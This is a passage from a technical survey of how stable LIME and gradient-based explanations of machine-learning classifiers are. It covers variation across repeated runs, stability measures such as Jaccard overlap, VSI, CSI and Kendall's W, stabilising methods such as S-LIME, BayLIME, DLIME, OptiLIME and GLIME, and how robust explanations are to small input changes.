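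In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) found that LIME's running time grew in proportion to the number of copies, and that a limit of 20 seconds allowed only about 100 copies for the image network Inception V3. At that rate, 10,000 copies would take more than half an hour. Faster hardware reduces the running time, but halving the standard error still takes four times as many calls to the classifier.

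The formula also shows that the misfit can't be determined from the variation alone. A misfit of 0.1 with 10,000 copies and a misfit of 0.01 with 100 copies both give a standard error of 0.002. With enough copies, a poor surrogate becomes as repeatable as a good one. *Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) states more generally that, in a Bayesian version of LIME, the uncertainty of the coefficients goes to zero as the number of copies grows, while the error term settles at the linear model's bias.

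LIME's unequal weights usually increase the variation, because copies with weights near zero contribute little to the fit. But a narrower kernel can reduce the misfit, so its net effect on stability depends on the classifier.

### What repeated runs look like in practice

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, distinguish three sources of uncertainty in LIME. The first is the random sample. The second is the choice of settings, such as the number of copies and how far they spread from the original input. The third is that LIME may make the same model look sensible on one input and arbitrary on another, even if both explanations are perfectly repeatable.

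To study the first two, they built data for which they knew which features determined the class. A decision tree divided inputs with eight features into six groups, called leaves, and a different set of three features decided the class within each leaf. They trained a random forest and a gradient boosting model, which both combine many decision trees, and ran LIME 100 times on one input from each leaf. They recorded the three features LIME selected each time.

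The selected features varied from run to run. On several leaves, LIME also mostly chose the features that the tree used to divide the data and missed those that decided the class within the leaf. For tables of numbers, LIME draws its altered copies from a normal distribution, by default with about the same spread as the training data. When Zhang and colleagues reduced this spread tenfold for an input on one leaf, LIME found the three locally important features for the random forest. LIME had therefore sampled too large a neighbourhood at the default setting, and more runs at that setting would not have corrected the error.

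Their other tests included stable cases. For one newsgroup post about cryptography, LIME chose "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom" on all 100 runs. For another post, using the same classifier, which was 92 percent accurate, LIME chose mostly uninformative words. They also ran LIME 50 times on each of two defendants whom COMPAS had rated high-risk. Since they had no access to COMPAS, they explained a random forest trained to imitate its ratings. The same five features, including race and age, recurred for both defendants.

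Zhang and colleagues called the COMPAS explanations trustworthy because they were consistent, and thought COMPAS itself probably uses demographic features. Calling the explanations trustworthy is reasonable if it means only that LIME's output was repeatable. Rudin's objection to ProPublica also applies to the claim about demographic features, because the model that imitates COMPAS could rely on race even if COMPAS does not.

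Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on a dataset of 569 breast tumours, each described by 30 measurements. Their random forest of 500 trees told benign from malignant tumours with about 95 percent accuracy. They ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen test case, with 1,000 altered copies and five selected features per run. Only three features appeared consistently, and even their order changed. The other two places went to different features on different runs. A doctor who saw a single run could not have told which three features were consistent.

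Zhao and colleagues show the same effect on a photograph that Inception V3 labels "Bernese mountain dog". Three runs with 100 copies each gave noticeably different sets of patches for and against the label. The default is ten times as many copies, so the example is better evidence of how LIME behaves under a time limit than of how it behaves in normal use.

### Measures based on which features appear

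Researchers have proposed many ways to measure such differences. The table below shows invented scores for four regions of a picture in three runs of LIME on the same picture and classifier.

| Region | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.06 |

The rankings are A, B, C, D on the first run, A, B, D, C on the second and A, C, B, D on the third. A user who sees only the top two regions gets A and B on the first two runs, and A and C on the third.

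**Selection frequency** is the share of runs in which a feature appears in the list. For lists of the top two features, it is 100 percent for A, 67 percent for B, 33 percent for C and zero for D. Zhang and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both use it. It identifies the unreliable features, but it doesn't show the order or size of the scores, or which features replace one another. A precise estimate also takes a fair number of runs. If a feature's true frequency is 90 percent, an estimate from 10 runs has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, compared with 3 for 100 runs.

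**Jaccard overlap** compares two lists by dividing the number of features they share by the number that appear in either. The first two runs have the same top two regions, so their overlap is 1. Each of them shares only A with the third run, out of three regions across both lists, so the overlap is 1/3. The average over the three pairs is 0.56.

Two lists with the same features in a different order have an overlap of 1, so Zhou and colleagues calculate the overlap separately for the top one, top two and so on. Over 20 runs on the breast tumour case, the averages were 0.61, 1.0, 1.0, 0.66 and 0.59. The top two features were always the same pair, but their order changed between runs. The 0.61 is consistent with one of them coming first on 15 runs and the other on five. The top-two overlap alone would not have shown this change.

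They repeated the test on a mathematical function whose local weights they knew. The overlap fell below 1 only at the second and fourth positions, where two variables had nearly equal weights, as the standard error formula would predict. The overlap was much lower for a neural network that predicted sepsis from 24 hourly readings of 25 variables, which LIME treats as 600 separate features. For the top five features, the overlap averaged 0.26 for one patient and 0.18 for another, so two runs shared only about one or two of their five features.

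The **variables stability index** (VSI), from Visani and colleagues, also averages over pairs of runs, but it divides the number of shared features by the length of the list. In the invented table, the three pairs score 1, 1/2 and 1/2, so the VSI is 67 out of 100. Like the Jaccard overlap, it does not depend on the order or size of the scores. Its value under chance also depends on the length of the list. If every run picked 7 of 20 features at random, as many as in Visani and colleagues' credit example, the VSI would average 35.

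*Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) uses the VSI to compare explanations of two kinds of classifier, a neural network and a set of boosted trees, across datasets of recorded processes. LIME's stability scores for the two classifiers had a rank correlation of only about 0.43, compared with 0.88 for the paper's proposed method. LIME's stability on one model is therefore a weak guide to its stability on another, which fits the derivation above, where the misfit $s$ depends on the classifier.

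### Measures based on the size of the scores

Visani and colleagues pair the VSI with the **coefficients stability index** (CSI). On every run, they calculate a 95 percent confidence interval for each selected feature's coefficient, extending 1.96 standard errors on either side. For each feature, they then find the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap. The CSI is the average of these shares over the features.

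Suppose every coefficient in the invented table has a standard error of 0.015. Two intervals then overlap if their coefficients differ by less than about 0.059. A is in the top two on all three runs, and two of its three pairs of intervals overlap. B is in the top two on two runs, and those intervals overlap. C is in the top two only once, so it has no pair to compare. The CSI is the average of 2/3 and 1, or about 83 on a scale from 0 to 100.

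If the standard errors were 0.03 instead, every pair would overlap and the CSI would be 100, even though the coefficients are the same. If the standard errors are correct, two 95 percent intervals for the same coefficient fail to overlap only about 0.6 percent of the time, however large the errors are. The CSI therefore shows whether the coefficients vary more than their standard errors predict, and it can be close to 100 even when they vary a great deal.

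*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) applies both indices to three versions of LIME on credit data. The VSI did not differ noticeably between them, while the CSI was 72 for the toolkit's own version and 63 and 65 for the two official ones. Values so far below 100 suggest that the formula for the intervals understated the real variation, possibly because it comes from a setting where a low weight marks a noisy observation rather than, as in LIME, a distant copy. When most of LIME's weights are close to zero, the intervals can be too narrow.

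The **coefficient of variation**, a simpler measure, divides the standard deviation of a feature's scores by their mean. All four regions in the table have a standard deviation of 0.04, but their means are 0.40, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.10, so their coefficients of variation are 0.10, 0.20, 0.29 and 0.40. This is helpful if a change of 0.04 matters more for a small score than for a large one, but it becomes misleading when the mean is near zero. A region with a mean of 0.001 and the same standard deviation would have a coefficient of 40, even though it would hardly ever appear in the explanation. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, avoid this by adding a small constant to the denominator, but the result then depends on the constant. The coefficient also doesn't directly show whether the ranking changed.

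### Measures based on the order

**Kendall's W** measures how well several rankings agree. Add up each region's ranks over the runs, and let $S$ be the sum of the squared distances of these totals from their mean. For $m$ runs and $d$ regions,

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(d^3-d)} .$$

The totals for A, B, C and D are 3, 7, 9 and 11, with a mean of 7.5, so $S$ is 35 and $W$ is 0.78. $W$ is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when all the totals are equal. Random rankings have an expected $W$ of $1/m$, which is 0.33 for three runs and 0.1 for ten.

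*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) instead uses the average Spearman rank correlation between pairs of runs, keeping the image, the classifier and the division into regions fixed. In the table, the pairs have correlations of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4, which average 0.67. When there are no ties, this average equals $(mW-1)/(m-1)$, so it contains the same information as $W$, but its expected value is zero for random rankings.

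Neither measure accounts for the size of the scores. The swap of C and D between the first and second runs lowers agreement as much as the swap of B and C between the first and third, although only the swap of B and C changes the top two. In a picture with many superpixels, swaps among regions with tiny scores can lower agreement even if users would never notice them.

*Inpainting Insights* (2026) limits this problem by keeping only the 10 superpixels with the largest average scores. Over 10 runs on each of 100 images, LIME's mean $W$ was 0.889. This fairly good agreement supports Ribeiro and colleagues' confidence, at least for the strongest regions. In tests on house-price data that repeated each explanation 200 times, Zhao and colleagues found much lower agreement when they gave LIME fewer than about 200 copies.

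Zhao and colleagues also propose a measure that gives more weight to important features. For each feature, they divide the variance of its ranks by the mean rank, a ratio called the **index of dispersion**. They then scale each run's scores to the same overall length and average the ratios, weighting each feature by its average share of the scaled scores. Lower values mean more consistent runs. In the invented table, the ratios are 0 for A, 0.14 for B, 0.33 for C and 0.09 for D, and the weights are about 0.47, 0.24, 0.17 and 0.12, so the weighted average is 0.10.

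They present this measure as a way to tell apart explanations that have the same ranking but different scores, but it does so only partly. If every run gives the same ranking, all the variances are zero and so is the measure, even if A's score is twice as high on one run as on another. The measure also has no fixed upper limit, which makes values hard to compare between pictures with different numbers of regions.

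**Sequential rank agreement** measures how far down the list the runs agree. *Sequential rank agreement methods for comparison of ranked lists* (2015) introduced it for lists such as genes ranked by their association with a disease. At depth $k$, it averages the spread of the ranks, measured here by the variance, over every item that reaches the top $k$ on at least one run. In the invented table, the variances are 0 for A, 1/3 for B, 1 for C and 1/3 for D. At depth one, only A counts, so the result is 0. At depth two, A, B and C count, and the average is 0.44. At depth three, D also counts, and the average is 0.42.

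A jump in this curve suggests where the dependable part of the list ends, which in the example is after the first region. The 2015 paper also compares the curve with the one that uninformative data would produce. Like the other rank measures, this one does not reflect the size of the scores, and it gives a curve instead of a single number. Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit, in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, combine it with the coefficient of variation to measure both the order and the scores. On four public credit datasets, they found that LIME and SHAP explanations were less stable for classifiers trained to minimise the cost of errors on each loan than for traditional classifiers, especially when one outcome was rare.

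Most of these measures do not need hundreds of runs. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) measures how well repeated runs separate the scores of different features. Its results for LIME changed little with the number of runs, except on one dataset, where five runs made the features look too distinct.

As Visani and colleagues acknowledge about their own indices, high values do not show that LIME's explanations are close to the model.

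### Separating the explainer's variation from the model's

So far the classifier has stayed fixed. Some researchers explain a whole collection of models, for example networks that differ only in their training seeds, because they want to know how uncertain the explanation is when the model itself is uncertain. The scores then vary for two reasons at once. Chen and colleagues separate them with the law of total variance. Let $R_j$ be the score of part $j$, $\theta$ the randomly chosen model and $\xi$ the explainer's random draw:

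$$\mathrm{Var}(R_j) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\bigl(\mathbb E_\xi[R_j \mid \theta]\bigr)}_{\text{model variability}} + \underbrace{\mathbb E_\theta\bigl[\mathrm{Var}_\xi(R_j \mid \theta)\bigr]}_{\text{explainer variability}} .$$

The first term is the variance that would remain if we averaged LIME's results over enough runs on each model to remove its noise. The second is the average variance between runs on the same model.

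Chen and colleagues explain networks that recognise disturbances in electric power signals. They run LIME once per sampled network, with 128 altered copies, and note that this estimates only the total variance. For example, single runs on three networks might score a region 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The networks may really differ, with no noise from LIME, or they may all have the same average score of 0.3, with LIME's noise producing the whole spread. One run per network can't distinguish these cases, because the variance within a network can't be calculated from a single score.

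A second run on each network separates the explainer variability from the model variability. Suppose three networks give pairs of scores of 0.20 and 0.24, 0.30 and 0.26, and 0.38 and 0.42. The variance within each pair is 0.0008, which estimates the explainer variability. The pair averages are 0.22, 0.28 and 0.40, and their variance is 0.0084. This includes half of the explainer variance, 0.0004, so the estimate of the model variability is 0.0080. About 90 percent of the total variance comes from differences between the networks, so drawing more copies would do little to reduce the total.

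*Uncertainty Quantification of Surrogate Explanations* (2021) had already distinguished the two sources of variation for image classifiers. In one demonstration, the surrogate's coefficients varied solely because randomly chosen members of a group of models made the predictions for the altered images. This kind of test isolates the effect of the models with little computation, but it does not measure how much variation LIME's own random sampling would add.

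Repeated runs on an unchanged model also provide a baseline for other comparisons. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) examines how explanations change when developers sort numerical features into a few bins. LIME's scores changed in all six conditions, but in only two was the change larger than the change from rerunning LIME with a different seed. Binning may still have had an effect in the other four, because the comparison used the same random seed before and after binning, but that effect was small relative to LIME's own variation. The paper recommends that anyone who claims a design choice destabilises an explanation also report how much the explanation changes when only the seed changes.

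## Methods that make surrogate explanations repeatable, and what they give up

The simplest way to make LIME repeatable is to fix its random seed, so that every run draws the same masks and returns the same scores. But the explanation still depends on an arbitrary sample, and the user can no longer see this. A useful remedy has to make different samples lead to the same explanation while keeping that explanation faithful to the classifier.

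*SLICE Stabilized LIME for Consistent Explanations for Image Classification* (Bora, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Inception V3 labels a picture "Egyptian cat" with probability 0.45. LIME counts some superpixels as evidence for the label on one run and against it on another. SLICE, a stabilised version of LIME, gives each highlighted superpixel the same sign on every run, though this alone does not establish that the sign is right.

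Researchers have tried to stabilise LIME by drawing more randomly altered copies of the input, adding prior knowledge, replacing the altered copies with training data, and changing which copies count as near the input.

### Drawing copies until the order settles

Zhou and colleagues' S-LIME changes how the lasso version of LIME chooses features. At each step, it takes the two candidates most correlated with the remaining error and tests whether a fresh sample would probably rank them in the same order.

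The test relies on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent draws is approximately normal. If $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ are the two correlations, their difference has a variance of about $v/n$, where $n$ is the number of copies and the sample provides an estimate of $v$. A fresh sample is just as noisy, so the differences found on two runs vary from each other with variance $2v/n$. S-LIME accepts the leading feature if

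$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2v}{n}} ,$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a significance level of 5 percent. If the difference is only $Z_p$ of these standard deviations, S-LIME starts again with about $n(Z_\alpha/Z_p)^2$ copies.

In the earlier example, the coefficients of two regions differ by 0.01, and the typical misfit is 0.1. With 1,000 copies, that difference is only 0.79 standard deviations, so the same rule requires about 4,330 copies. The chance that two runs rank the regions differently then falls from 23 percent to about 2 percent. If the two regions were equally important, adding copies would never settle their order, so S-LIME needs an upper limit on the number of copies.

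With a limit of 10,000 copies, all 20 runs on the breast tumour case gave the same first four features, and the average overlap of the top five rose from 0.59 to 0.85. For 50 patients in the sepsis data, a limit of 100,000 copies raised the top-five overlap from 0.34 to 0.99. But for a support vector machine trained on the tumour data, the same limit raised the overlap only from 0.18 to 0.67.

The price is computing time. At the speed that Zhao and colleagues measured for Inception V3, 100,000 copies would take more than five hours.

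Some of this effort corrects a weakness of the lasso. Zhou and colleagues built the model $x_1 + 0.75x_2 + 0.7x_3$ and found that with 1,000 copies, about 20 percent of runs selected $x_3$ before $x_2$. When the lasso selects its first features, the effects of the others are still in the error and act as noise. Because the model is exactly linear, ordinary least squares would have needed only a handful of copies.

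Zhou and colleagues measured only agreement between runs, which even a poor surrogate can reach with enough copies.

### Reporting how uncertain the scores are

BayesLIME, from *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, keeps LIME's coefficients and adds an interval to each. It treats the surrogate's misfit as random noise, with less noise for copies near the input, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate a probability distribution for every coefficient. The mean of that distribution is LIME's coefficient. Two runs with random masks therefore differ as much as two runs of LIME, but the user can see from the intervals how uncertain each coefficient is. For one person in the COMPAS data, 100 copies gave overlapping intervals, so no feature clearly ranked first. With 2,000 copies, the intervals were narrow enough to show that being female mattered most.

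The method also estimates how many copies a user needs. To know a coefficient to within $\pm W$ with 95 percent probability, the total is about

$$n = \frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2} ,$$

where $s^2$ is the average squared misfit, weighted by closeness to the input, and $\bar\pi$ is the average weight. With equal weights, this is the earlier formula for the standard error solved for $n$. A misfit of 0.1 and a target of ±0.01 require about 1,540 copies. For pictures of the handwritten digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the picture and the precision, so no single default suits every input.

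BayesLIME can also favour copies whose outputs the surrogate is least able to predict, instead of drawing them all at random. On pictures of French bulldogs, the fit stabilised within a couple of hundred calls to the classifier, compared with more than 1,000 for random copies.

To check the intervals, the paper compared them with LIME's coefficients from 10,000 copies. On tables, digits and photographs, the 95 percent intervals from 100 copies contained those coefficients 91 to 97 percent of the time. The intervals are therefore a good guide to sampling noise. They don't measure how far LIME's explanation is from what the network used, because they were compared with LIME's own coefficients.

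In a further test, the researchers hid the highest-ranked regions of pictures of digits and asked 31 people to recognise the digits. The participants made mistakes on 30.7 percent of the pictures with BayesLIME's rankings and 25.7 percent with LIME's. This shows that the hidden regions mattered to people, but the network might rely on others. The paper's headline figure, a 53 percent average gain in stability, is for small changes to the input rather than repeated runs.

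### Adding prior knowledge

BayLIME, from Zhao and colleagues, uses Bayes' rule to change the coefficients. The user supplies an expected score for each feature, $\mu_0$, and a precision $\lambda$, which sets how strongly the method trusts it. For a single numerical feature on a standard scale, and copies with equal weight $w$, the result is

$$\hat\beta = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\mu_0 + \frac{\alpha w n}{\lambda + \alpha w n}\,\hat\beta_{\text{data}} .$$

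Here $\hat\beta_{\text{data}}$ is the coefficient from the $n$ sampled copies, and $\alpha$ is the precision of the data, which is high when the misfit is small. The prior acts like $\lambda/(\alpha w)$ extra copies that are the same on every run, so it reduces the sampling noise.

The damping works whether or not the prior is right. In the invented example below, the prior counts as much as 200 copies and each run draws 100, so the prior has two thirds of the influence. The second column shows the scores LIME would give with unlimited copies.

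| Feature | Unlimited copies | Prior | LIME, run 1 | LIME, run 2 | With prior, run 1 | With prior, run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Without the prior, LIME's first run ranks B first and its second correctly ranks A first. With the prior, both runs wrongly rank B first. The scores vary only a third as much because the classifier's outputs have only a third of the influence on them. An infinitely strong prior would make the runs agree perfectly, but it would also produce the same explanation for every classifier. With 10,000 copies, the prior's share of the influence falls to 2 percent and A ranks first again, but the prior would also be much less necessary.

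Zhao and colleagues saw signs of this in their experiments on house prices. With an informative prior, agreement across 200 runs could be high with very few copies, fall as more were added, and then rise again. The initial agreement came from the prior, which never changes. They acknowledge that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", and advise taking priors only from trustworthy sources.

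They also tested faithfulness on traffic-sign networks with a backdoor, which misread a sign when it carries a small patch called the trigger. Because the trigger causes the mistake, a good explanation should highlight it. The score was the area shared by the highlighted region and the trigger, divided by the total area they cover. For two kinds of backdoor, LIME scored 0.385 and 0.599, and BayLIME scored 0.406 and 0.637. BayLIME's prior came from NeuralCleanse, a tool that searches for triggers, which scored only 0 and 0.150 by itself. Even this inaccurate prior improved the scores slightly.

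With Grad-CAM as the prior, BayLIME also did better than LIME on deletion and insertion scores, mainly with 100 to 400 copies. But Grad-CAM and NeuralCleanse priors both come from examining the network being explained, whereas the prior in the main experiments on agreement between runs came from LIME's explanations of similar inputs. The favourable faithfulness results therefore don't show that a prior taken from LIME's explanations gives faithful explanations.

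### Using training data instead of random copies

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) removes random sampling from explanations of predictions on tabular data, such as medical records. It repeatedly merges the most similar training cases into clusters and stops when the next merge would join groups that are much further apart. To explain a prediction for a new patient, it finds the most similar training case and fits a linear model to that case's whole cluster.

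The 2019 DLIME paper ran DLIME and LIME 10 times each on one randomly chosen patient for each combination of three datasets and two classifiers. The average Jaccard distance between explanations, which is one minus their overlap, was zero for DLIME and between 9 and 58 percent for LIME. DLIME had to score zero because none of its steps is random, and LIME with a fixed seed would also score zero. The paper did not test whether DLIME's explanations matched the classifiers.

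Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020) warn in *OptiLIME* that DLIME may approximate the classifier badly in regions with few training points. In Zafar and Khan's experiments, all three datasets produced two clusters, so a patient's "neighbourhood" was one of two large groups. The hepatitis dataset had 80 complete records, 64 of them used for training. If the clusters were equal in size, each would have 32 patients from which to estimate the effects of about 20 features. Zafar and Khan concede that dataset size may affect accuracy.

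The explanation also depends on which patients happen to be in the training data. A different sample of 64 patients could produce different clusters and a different explanation, but repeated runs on the original sample would not show this.

DLIME has the advantage of using real cases, whereas LIME's random copies can combine values that never occur together, such as a child's age with an adult's weight. The classifier's outputs on such copies may be meaningless. *Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability* (2021), the later journal version, makes this argument and tests the method on six public and six synthetic datasets. It adds a quality measure that compares the surrogate's coefficients with those of the original model. This measure tests more than repeatability, but it requires a model with readable coefficients.

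The journal version reports better results for DLIME-Tree, which replaces the linear surrogate with a small random forest. Trees can represent interactions, so even a single tree could reproduce all four outputs of the earlier two-region picture exactly, which the linear surrogate could not do.

DLIME is hard to apply to images because LIME usually explains them using copies of the same photograph with different patches missing, and a training set does not contain such copies. Zafar and Khan left images to future work.

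### Choosing the kernel width

Visani and colleagues' OptiLIME keeps the random copies but adjusts the kernel width. A wider kernel lets more copies influence the linear surrogate, but the surrogate then has to approximate the classifier over a larger region.

Suppose the classifier's output is $x^2$ and we want to explain it at $x=1$. Write $u$ for the distance from 1, so that the output is $1 + 2u + u^2$. If the weighted copies have a normal distribution around 1 with standard deviation $h$, the linear part of the output has variance $4h^2$ and the curved part has variance $2h^4$. The surrogate captures only the linear part, so its fit is

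$$R^2 = \frac{4h^2}{4h^2+2h^4} = \frac{1}{1+h^2/2} .$$

This gives 0.89 for $h = 0.5$, 0.67 for $h = 1$ and 0.33 for $h = 2$. An OptiLIME user chooses an acceptable $R^2$, for example 0.9, and the method searches for the widest kernel that achieves it, which here has $h$ of about 0.47.

A narrow kernel makes LIME unstable mainly because few of the altered copies get much weight. Suppose LIME draws the copies from a standard normal distribution around the input, and the kernel reduces their spread in each feature to $h$. The average weight of a copy is then $h$ with one feature and $h^d$ with $d$ features. With 10 features and $h = 0.47$, 5,000 copies have a total weight of less than 3 on average, where an unaltered copy has a weight of 1.

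Visani and colleagues found that widening the kernel on a toy curve with one variable lowered $R^2$ and raised the coefficients stability index. The actual gain in stability may be smaller than the index suggests, because the index compares confidence intervals that can be too narrow when most weights are near zero.

They then applied OptiLIME, with a target $R^2$ of 0.9, to a model that predicts the risk of death from 79 medical features. Explaining the predictions for two people took 123 and 147 seconds on a laptop. According to the explanations, one more year of age would raise the predicted risk by 3.56 points for the person aged 65 and by 0.79 for the person aged 49. A very wide kernel would average over such differences.

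For the younger person, the search needed a narrower kernel, and both stability indices were low. OptiLIME therefore doesn't guarantee a stable explanation. It finds the most stable one that fits well enough, and the user can accept a worse fit to gain stability. Fit is also measured only on LIME's own weighted copies. Visani and colleagues judged the explanations medically meaningful but did not test them against known evidence.

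### Drawing copies where they count

The trade-off between stability and local fit arises partly because LIME samples altered copies of the input from a wide area around it and gives most of them very little weight. Tan and colleagues trace LIME's instability on images to these small weights. In their formula, a copy of a 20-superpixel image that is missing one superpixel gets a weight of about $10^{-7}$. Only about one random copy in 50,000 is missing at most one superpixel, so a sample of 1,000 usually contains no such copy.

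The squared errors then almost vanish from LIME's objective, and the ridge penalty dominates. In the version without an intercept, the coefficients are approximately

$$\hat\beta \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_i \pi_i\,y_i\,z_i .$$

They are all close to zero, and a region's rank depends mostly on whether it happened to be visible in the few copies with the fewest regions missing. On 100 ImageNet pictures, LIME's top 20 regions overlapped by only about 0.4 on average at the default width, even with more than 2,000 copies.

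Visani and colleagues recommend dropping the penalty because the classifier's outputs contain no random noise for it to suppress. Tan and colleagues found that dropping it helped only a little at narrow widths. Dropping the weights helped more, because without them every copy contributes to the fit.

Tan and colleagues' remedy, GLIME-Binomial, builds the weights into the sampling. It keeps each region with probability $1/(1+e^{-1/\sigma^2})$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width, and weights all copies equally. With unlimited copies, it gives the same explanation as LIME. They report that at the default width it becomes stable with only 200 to 400 copies.

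At the default width of 0.25, the published formula removes a region with a probability of about $10^{-7}$. A run with 400 copies of a 100-region picture makes 40,000 choices about whether to remove a region, so it would remove 0.0045 regions on average. Almost every run would show the classifier only the intact picture, and these runs would agree because they contained no information about which regions matter.

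The experiments may have used cosine distance instead of the distance in the formula, but then most weights would not be tiny, so tiny weights could not explain LIME's instability. The results for wider kernels are more convincing. At a width of 1, the formula removes about 27 percent of the regions, and GLIME-Binomial still needed fewer copies than LIME to reach a similar stability.

Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds random noise to the input instead of removing regions, so the user does not have to choose a replacement colour. This makes it similar to SmoothGrad. It also means that GLIME-Gauss measures how the output responds to slight changes in the picture rather than to the loss of a region.

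The GLIME versions had a higher $R^2$ than LIME, but each method's $R^2$ measures fit to its own kind of copies. A linear surrogate may fit slightly noisy pictures well and still fail to predict what happens when a region disappears.

Tan and colleagues also asked 10 people to rate explanations from 1 to 5. For correct predictions, participants rated how well the explanations matched their intuition, and GLIME averaged 3.37 to LIME's 2.96. For incorrect predictions, they rated how much the explanations helped them understand the mistake, and GLIME averaged 3.42 to LIME's 2.33. The first comparison measures plausibility. The second is closer to how a developer would use an explanation, but the participants did not know what had caused the mistakes, so they could have preferred a convincing explanation that was wrong.

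## Whether explanations survive small input changes and retraining

A plain gradient map needs none of these repairs, because it uses no random sampling and returns the same scores on every run. It can still give very different scores to two inputs that are almost identical. This happens in the one-input network from earlier, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$. When $x$ rises from 0.999 to 1.001, the output rises only from 0.999 to 1, but the gradient falls from 1 to 0. With a baseline of 0, the Integrated Gradients score for $x$ rises only from 0.999 to 1.

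A deep network built from ReLUs has a great many such bends, and a slight change to a picture can cross a lot of them at once. Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, worked out how far the gradient can move in a simpler case, a single-layer model $f(x) = H(w\cdot x)$ with a smooth function $H$. By the chain rule the gradient is $H'(w\cdot x)\,w$. It always points in the direction of $w$, and only its length depends on the input. Between two inputs $x$ and $x'$ it therefore changes by

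$$\bigl|H'(w\cdot x') - H'(w\cdot x)\bigr|\,\lVert w\rVert \;\le\; \sup|H''|\;\lVert w\rVert^2\,\lVert x'-x\rVert .$$

The second derivative $H''$ is the curvature, which measures how fast the slope changes. Large weights both lengthen the gradient and turn a small change in $x$ into a large change in $w\cdot x$. The formula gives only an upper limit, and it gives no limit at a sharp bend like the ReLU's, where the curvature is infinite.

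### Two measures of input stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed a measure in 2018 that compares the change in the explanation with the change in the input. It is a local Lipschitz constant, the largest such ratio in a small neighbourhood:

$$L(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x')\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert},$$

where $\phi(x)$ is the list of scores for input $x$. For the one-input network at $x = 0.999$, neighbours just past the bend give the gradient a ratio of nearly 1,000. For Integrated Gradients the ratio never exceeds 1.

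$L$ is hard to interpret by itself. Multiplying every score by ten makes $L$ ten times as large, although the heatmap looks the same. An explainer that returned the same map for every picture would get $L = 0$, the best possible score. With LIME, the numerator also contains sampling noise, which doesn't shrink as $x'$ approaches $x$, so the noise alone can make the ratio grow without limit.

Relative output stability (ROS) compares the change in the explanation with the change in the model's output instead. In Bhusal and colleagues' version,

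$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\bigl\lVert (\phi(x)-\phi(x'))/\phi(x)\bigr\rVert}{\max\bigl(\lVert z(x)-z(x')\rVert,\ \varepsilon_{\min}\bigr)} .$$

Here $z$ is the list of class scores before the network converts them to probabilities, the division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, and $\varepsilon_{\min}$ prevents division by zero. The measure includes only neighbours with the same predicted class as the original input. A high value means the map changed a lot while the model's scores changed little, so lower values are better.

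Both measures are based on the worst neighbour, but researchers usually test only a limited number of random ones. Deliberate changes can have a larger effect than random ones. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (Văduva, Oprea and Bâra, 2026) describes earlier work which found that crafted, imperceptible changes can drastically alter an explanation while the prediction stays the same.

### Is the explainer at fault, or the model?

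A map may change because the explainer is unstable, or because it correctly reflects a change in the model's slope, as in the one-input network. One way to test which is to keep the explainer and change the model. Bhusal and colleagues trained three versions of the same network on each of three sets of small or medium-sized images. The first version had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered slightly to raise its error, so that small changes to a training image don't alter its answer. The third had adversarial training plus feature-map smoothing, a block that blurs the activation maps after an early layer, mixes them and adds the result to the originals. They then computed gradient maps and Integrated Gradients for 1,000 test images per dataset that all three versions classified correctly.

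In one study, researchers tested the stability of saliency maps by adding random noise that left the prediction unchanged. They compared the maps before and after using the structural similarity index, which measures how well the local patterns of two images match. Ordinary networks had the least stable maps on all three datasets. Adversarial training improved the similarity, and smoothing improved it further, with the largest gain on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of the ImageNet photographs.

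The explainer stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from retraining the networks. This supports the defenders of gradients, because at least part of the instability accurately reflected networks whose gradients change sharply.

The other measurements are less clear-cut. The table gives the results for the plain gradient. Sparsity is the Gini index, which is 0 if all pixels have equal scores and approaches 1 if a few pixels hold nearly all of the total score. Faithfulness is the average fall in the model's output as the highest-ranked pixels are removed, so higher is better.

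| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Sparsity | ROS (lower is better) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | ordinary | 89.9% | 0.54 | 11.03 | 0.22 |
| | adversarial | 79.9% | 0.74 | 13.12 | 0.21 |
| | adversarial, smoothed | 80.3% | 0.73 | 11.77 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 90.9% | 0.49 | 2.33 | 0.20 |
| | adversarial | 80.5% | 0.68 | 2.55 | 0.23 |
| | adversarial, smoothed | 80.8% | 0.67 | 2.54 | 0.24 |
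| ImageNette | ordinary | 96.3% | 0.51 | 2.74 | 0.13 |
| | adversarial | 70.8% | 0.53 | 2.88 | 0.13 |
| | adversarial, smoothed | 66.6% | 0.54 | 2.77 | 0.19 |

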